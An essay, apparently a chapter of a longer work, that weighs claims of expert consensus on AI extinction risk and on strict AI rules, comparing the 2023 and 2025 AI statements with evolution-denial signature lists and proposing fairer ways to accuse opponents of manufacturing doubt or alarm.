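| Check | "Experts agree that AI may cause extinction" | "The scientific case for strict rules is closed" |
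|---|---|---|
| 1. Expert standing | Failed. Many experts take the possibility seriously, but others reject it. | Failed. Experts disagree about which rules would work. |
| 2. Accurate description | Failed, for the same reason | Failed, for the same reason |
| 3. Research | Passed. Many who warn also study how models misbehave. | Mixed. There is much research on the dangers and little on whether strict rules reduce them. |
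| 4. Standard of proof | Unknown. Short public warnings rarely mention what would change the signers' minds. | Unknown. It depends on what would count as proof of safety. |
| 5. False alternative | Passed | Failed, if the argument is that AI nobody has proved safe must be dangerous |
| 6. Origin | Unknown | Unknown |
| 7. Conduct | Mixed. Some gave up jobs or money, while others kept building. | Unknown. It depends on the campaigner. |

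In each column the first two failures rest on one fact, so they count once. Neither column shows bad faith.

**Extinction.** The best-known warning is a single sentence from 2023, stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives a modest aim, to make it widely known that a growing number of experts take such risks seriously, and that description of expert opinion was accurate. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and described the signers as "establishing" the risk as one of the world's most important problems. This was an overstatement, because signing a statement can declare a priority but is not evidence of the risk itself.

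The word "may" can also mislead. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 10,000 and another who puts it at 1 in 2 both think that AI may cause it. A legislator who hears that they agree will probably imagine something nearer the second figure. It would be accurate to tell her that many leading researchers think extinction is possible, that their estimates vary enormously, and that some experts dismiss the idea. She could also hear that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*), though people can support that policy without expecting extinction.

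The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do worst on the conduct check, because they signed the 2023 statement and kept building AI. An innocent explanation is that a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making anyone safer. Someone who believed this would want a rule that stopped everyone at once. Anthropic now asks for an agency with the power to block releases, OpenAI has not taken a position on that power, and Google prefers certification. A company risks little by asking for a rule until a legislature is close to passing it, so the companies' lobbying on actual bills will be better evidence than these positions.

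**Strict rules.** The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* comes close to the second claim. Its signers want a ban on developing AI that far outperforms humans at almost everything, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and strong public support. They want the burden of proof to fall on developers, but they do not claim that the science is settled.

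The philosopher Price (2024) defends a burden of this kind in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Criminal courts similarly make the prosecution prove its case because convicting an innocent person is so bad. For a danger to the whole species, he suggests commercial flying as a crude guide. The most risk anyone should accept would then be about that of a serious accident on a flight, or one in 10 million.

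One objection is that a tiny chance of a big enough disaster would then be enough to forbid almost anything. Price replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. They are, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider these same estimates too unreliable to guide policy. Price argues only for taking the danger seriously. A particular law needs further support, because a strict rule might delay useful medicines or fail to stop the disaster.

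Still, if Price is right, a campaigner can argue for precaution while admitting that the science is unsettled. For some rules, she can rely on claims that experts accept. They agree that users can get around safeguards, which is a good reason to make companies test their models and report incidents.

The Future of Life Institute should also say what evidence would be enough, a question that Representative Lofgren left open in California. Experts do not yet agree on whether people could lose control of AI, so a broad consensus that it is safe may be decades away. People who want a permanent ban should say so, because a demand that nobody can meet has the same effect.

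### Why signature lists prove little

Both AI statements became famous for their signers. Supporters of intelligent design had used the same method since 2001, when the Discovery Institute began the list of doubters that DeWolf cites as evidence of a real dispute over evolution. The list had more than 1,000 names by 2019, but fewer than a fifth of the first 105 signers were biologists. The wording was loose enough that a biologist could sign it while accepting evolution and thinking that mechanisms besides mutation and natural selection also matter. Several signers accepted that living things share common ancestors.

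The National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution, answered with a parody called *Project Steve*. It is a list of scientists who support evolution, open only to those named Steve or a variant such as Stephanie or Esteban. People had often asked NCSE for an ordinary list of thousands of scientists, but it refused because it did not want the public to think that the longer list settles a scientific question.

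The joke contains a rough calculation. About 1% of Americans have such a name, so each signer stands for about 100 scientists. By October 2016 the list had 1,400 names, as NCSE reported, which suggests

1,400 × 100 = 140,000 supporters.

By the same calculation, a list of 1,000 doubters should contain about ten Steves, so the Steves favour evolution by about 140 to 1. The two organisations may not have recruited equally hard, and Steves are not a perfect sample of scientists, but no plausible correction would close so large a gap.

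A supporter of intelligent design could reply that nobody had disputed which side had the majority. WordDisk's *Project Steve* reproduces one such reply, that the more interesting question was whether any serious scientists dissent. This is a fair account of what a list can show, since a list proves that some people hold a view but leaves out everyone who declined to sign or was never asked.

| List | What the signers endorsed | Who signed |
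|---|---|---|
| Discovery Institute, from 2001 | Doubt that mutation and natural selection explain life's complexity | People with doctorates, many in unrelated fields |
| Project Steve | Evolution, and keeping intelligent design out of science classes | Scientists with doctorates called Steve |
| AI statement, 2023 | Making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Leading AI scientists, company heads and scholars in other fields |
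| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | A ban until there is consensus on safety and public support | Scientists, politicians, celebrities and the public |

The 2023 statement is better evidence than the Discovery Institute's list because of who signed it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, as well as writers of standard AI textbooks, so worry about extinction is not limited to cranks. But the statement was short enough for people with very different views to sign. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely, but worth some effort to prevent, could sign it honestly. The organisers noted that no leaders from Meta had signed, and a reader cannot tell from the list how many other researchers shared their reluctance.

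The 2025 statement is weaker evidence of what experts think, although it has far more names. On the day of its release, AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities had signed, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. One version of the statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from another group's petition, and the Future of Life Institute has since shown a total of 134,015. The organisers check email addresses and remove duplicates, which helps to show that the signers are real people but doesn't test whether they know anything about AI. Even if all the first 700 had been AI researchers, they would make up about 0.5% of the latest total.

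Public support is one of the statement's two conditions, so a large number of ordinary signers is relevant to it, but presenting them as experts is a mistake. The Change.org petition *Stand with Nobel Laureates and ex-Military Calling to Ban AI Superintelligence* counts Prince Harry and Meghan Markle among "over 800 experts". That fails the accurate description check as clearly as the climate declaration whose signers worked in unrelated fields.

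### When the accusation does harm

Some dissent does damage science. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, describe how climate scientists have had to answer an endless series of unhelpful objections. Attacks also made some of them afraid to study certain subjects or to state their conclusions as firmly as they thought right. The two philosophers propose that dissent from a scientific claim is harmful when four conditions hold together:

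1. wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences;
2. the dissenting research breaks the established standards of its field;
3. the dissenters tolerate risks to the public more readily than risks to producers;
4. those two risks fall mostly on different people.

Tobacco research that the industry designed to miss the link with cancer would meet all four criteria. A company that played down the danger of biological weapons might meet the first, third and fourth. The second is harder to apply to AI, because methods for testing models are still new and researchers have few established standards to break. On this account, much of the doubt about AI catastrophes does not yet count as harmful, even if it is mistaken.

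De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue that such criteria cannot reliably pick out bad dissent. To apply them, someone has to decide which standards are sound and how bad each kind of error would be, and the two sides often disagree about those questions. A scientist who is sure of the consensus will tend to find that her opponents meet every condition. The two philosophers also worry that campaigns against dissenters silence useful critics and hide disagreements about values behind an argument about science. Their objection is strong against using the criteria to decide who may speak, but weaker against using them to decide which claims to check first.

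Sceptics can be silenced politely. *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes policy discussions in which people apologise for sounding like sceptics before they raise doubts about superhuman AI. Salvaggio calls the people who worry about AI well-meaning, but finds that they treat a demand for evidence as unhelpful. His view that much of the models' apparent progress comes from better presentation looks weak after the gains of the past year. He also warns that exaggerating what AI can do leads people to trust unreliable systems. Anyone who cares about safety should want to hear that warning, and would miss it by dismissing him as a merchant of doubt.

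People who warn of danger get the same treatment. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand and contrasted "fearmongering" with serious discussion. Price objects that the editors attacked the motives of leading scientists without having the expertise to dismiss their argument. He cites the space shuttle Challenger as an example of where such disdain can lead. The night before the 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to wait, and their managers overruled them. The seals failed, and all seven crew members died.

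Engineers who warn of danger and critics who doubt them both need someone to check their claims before discussing their motives. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he argued that small models might also be dangerous, which turned out to be a good point. A supporter of the bill who treated it only as an excuse for the veto would have learned nothing from it.

### How to make the charge fairly

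Sometimes the charge is true, and people should be able to make it. Three rules make it fairer and also harder to brush aside.

Critics should answer an argument before they question the speaker's motives. If the argument is wrong, the audience needs to know why, even if the speaker's motives are good. Answering it first also spares the critic an embarrassing mistake if the argument turns out to be right.

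"They are denying the science" could refer to any of half a dozen claims about AI, some of them disputed. The accuser should quote the statement she objects to, say who made it and when, and show that experts largely agreed on the matter at the time. If she alleges manufactured alarm, she should instead show that experts were divided.

**Accusers should show evidence of purpose separately.** A false statement shows only that someone was wrong. To call it a tactic, an accuser needs more evidence, such as a planning document or a series of errors that all favour the same side. Without that, she can still call the statement misleading and ask for a correction.

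The table applies these rules to one example from each side.

| Unfair | Fair |
|---|---|
| "The tech lobby is selling doubt, just like Big Tobacco." | "In 2024 the NetChoice coalition told Governor Newsom that research had ruled out an existential threat. It relied on one study, which was mainly about a different danger. It should correct the letter." |
| "The doomers have invented a consensus." | "This petition counts celebrities among its experts. Many AI researchers do fear extinction, but a list of signatures can't show how many." |

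The fair versions are duller and less likely to spread online, but the people they criticise can answer them. If the coalition or the petitioners have a good explanation, they can give it without first having to prove they are honest.
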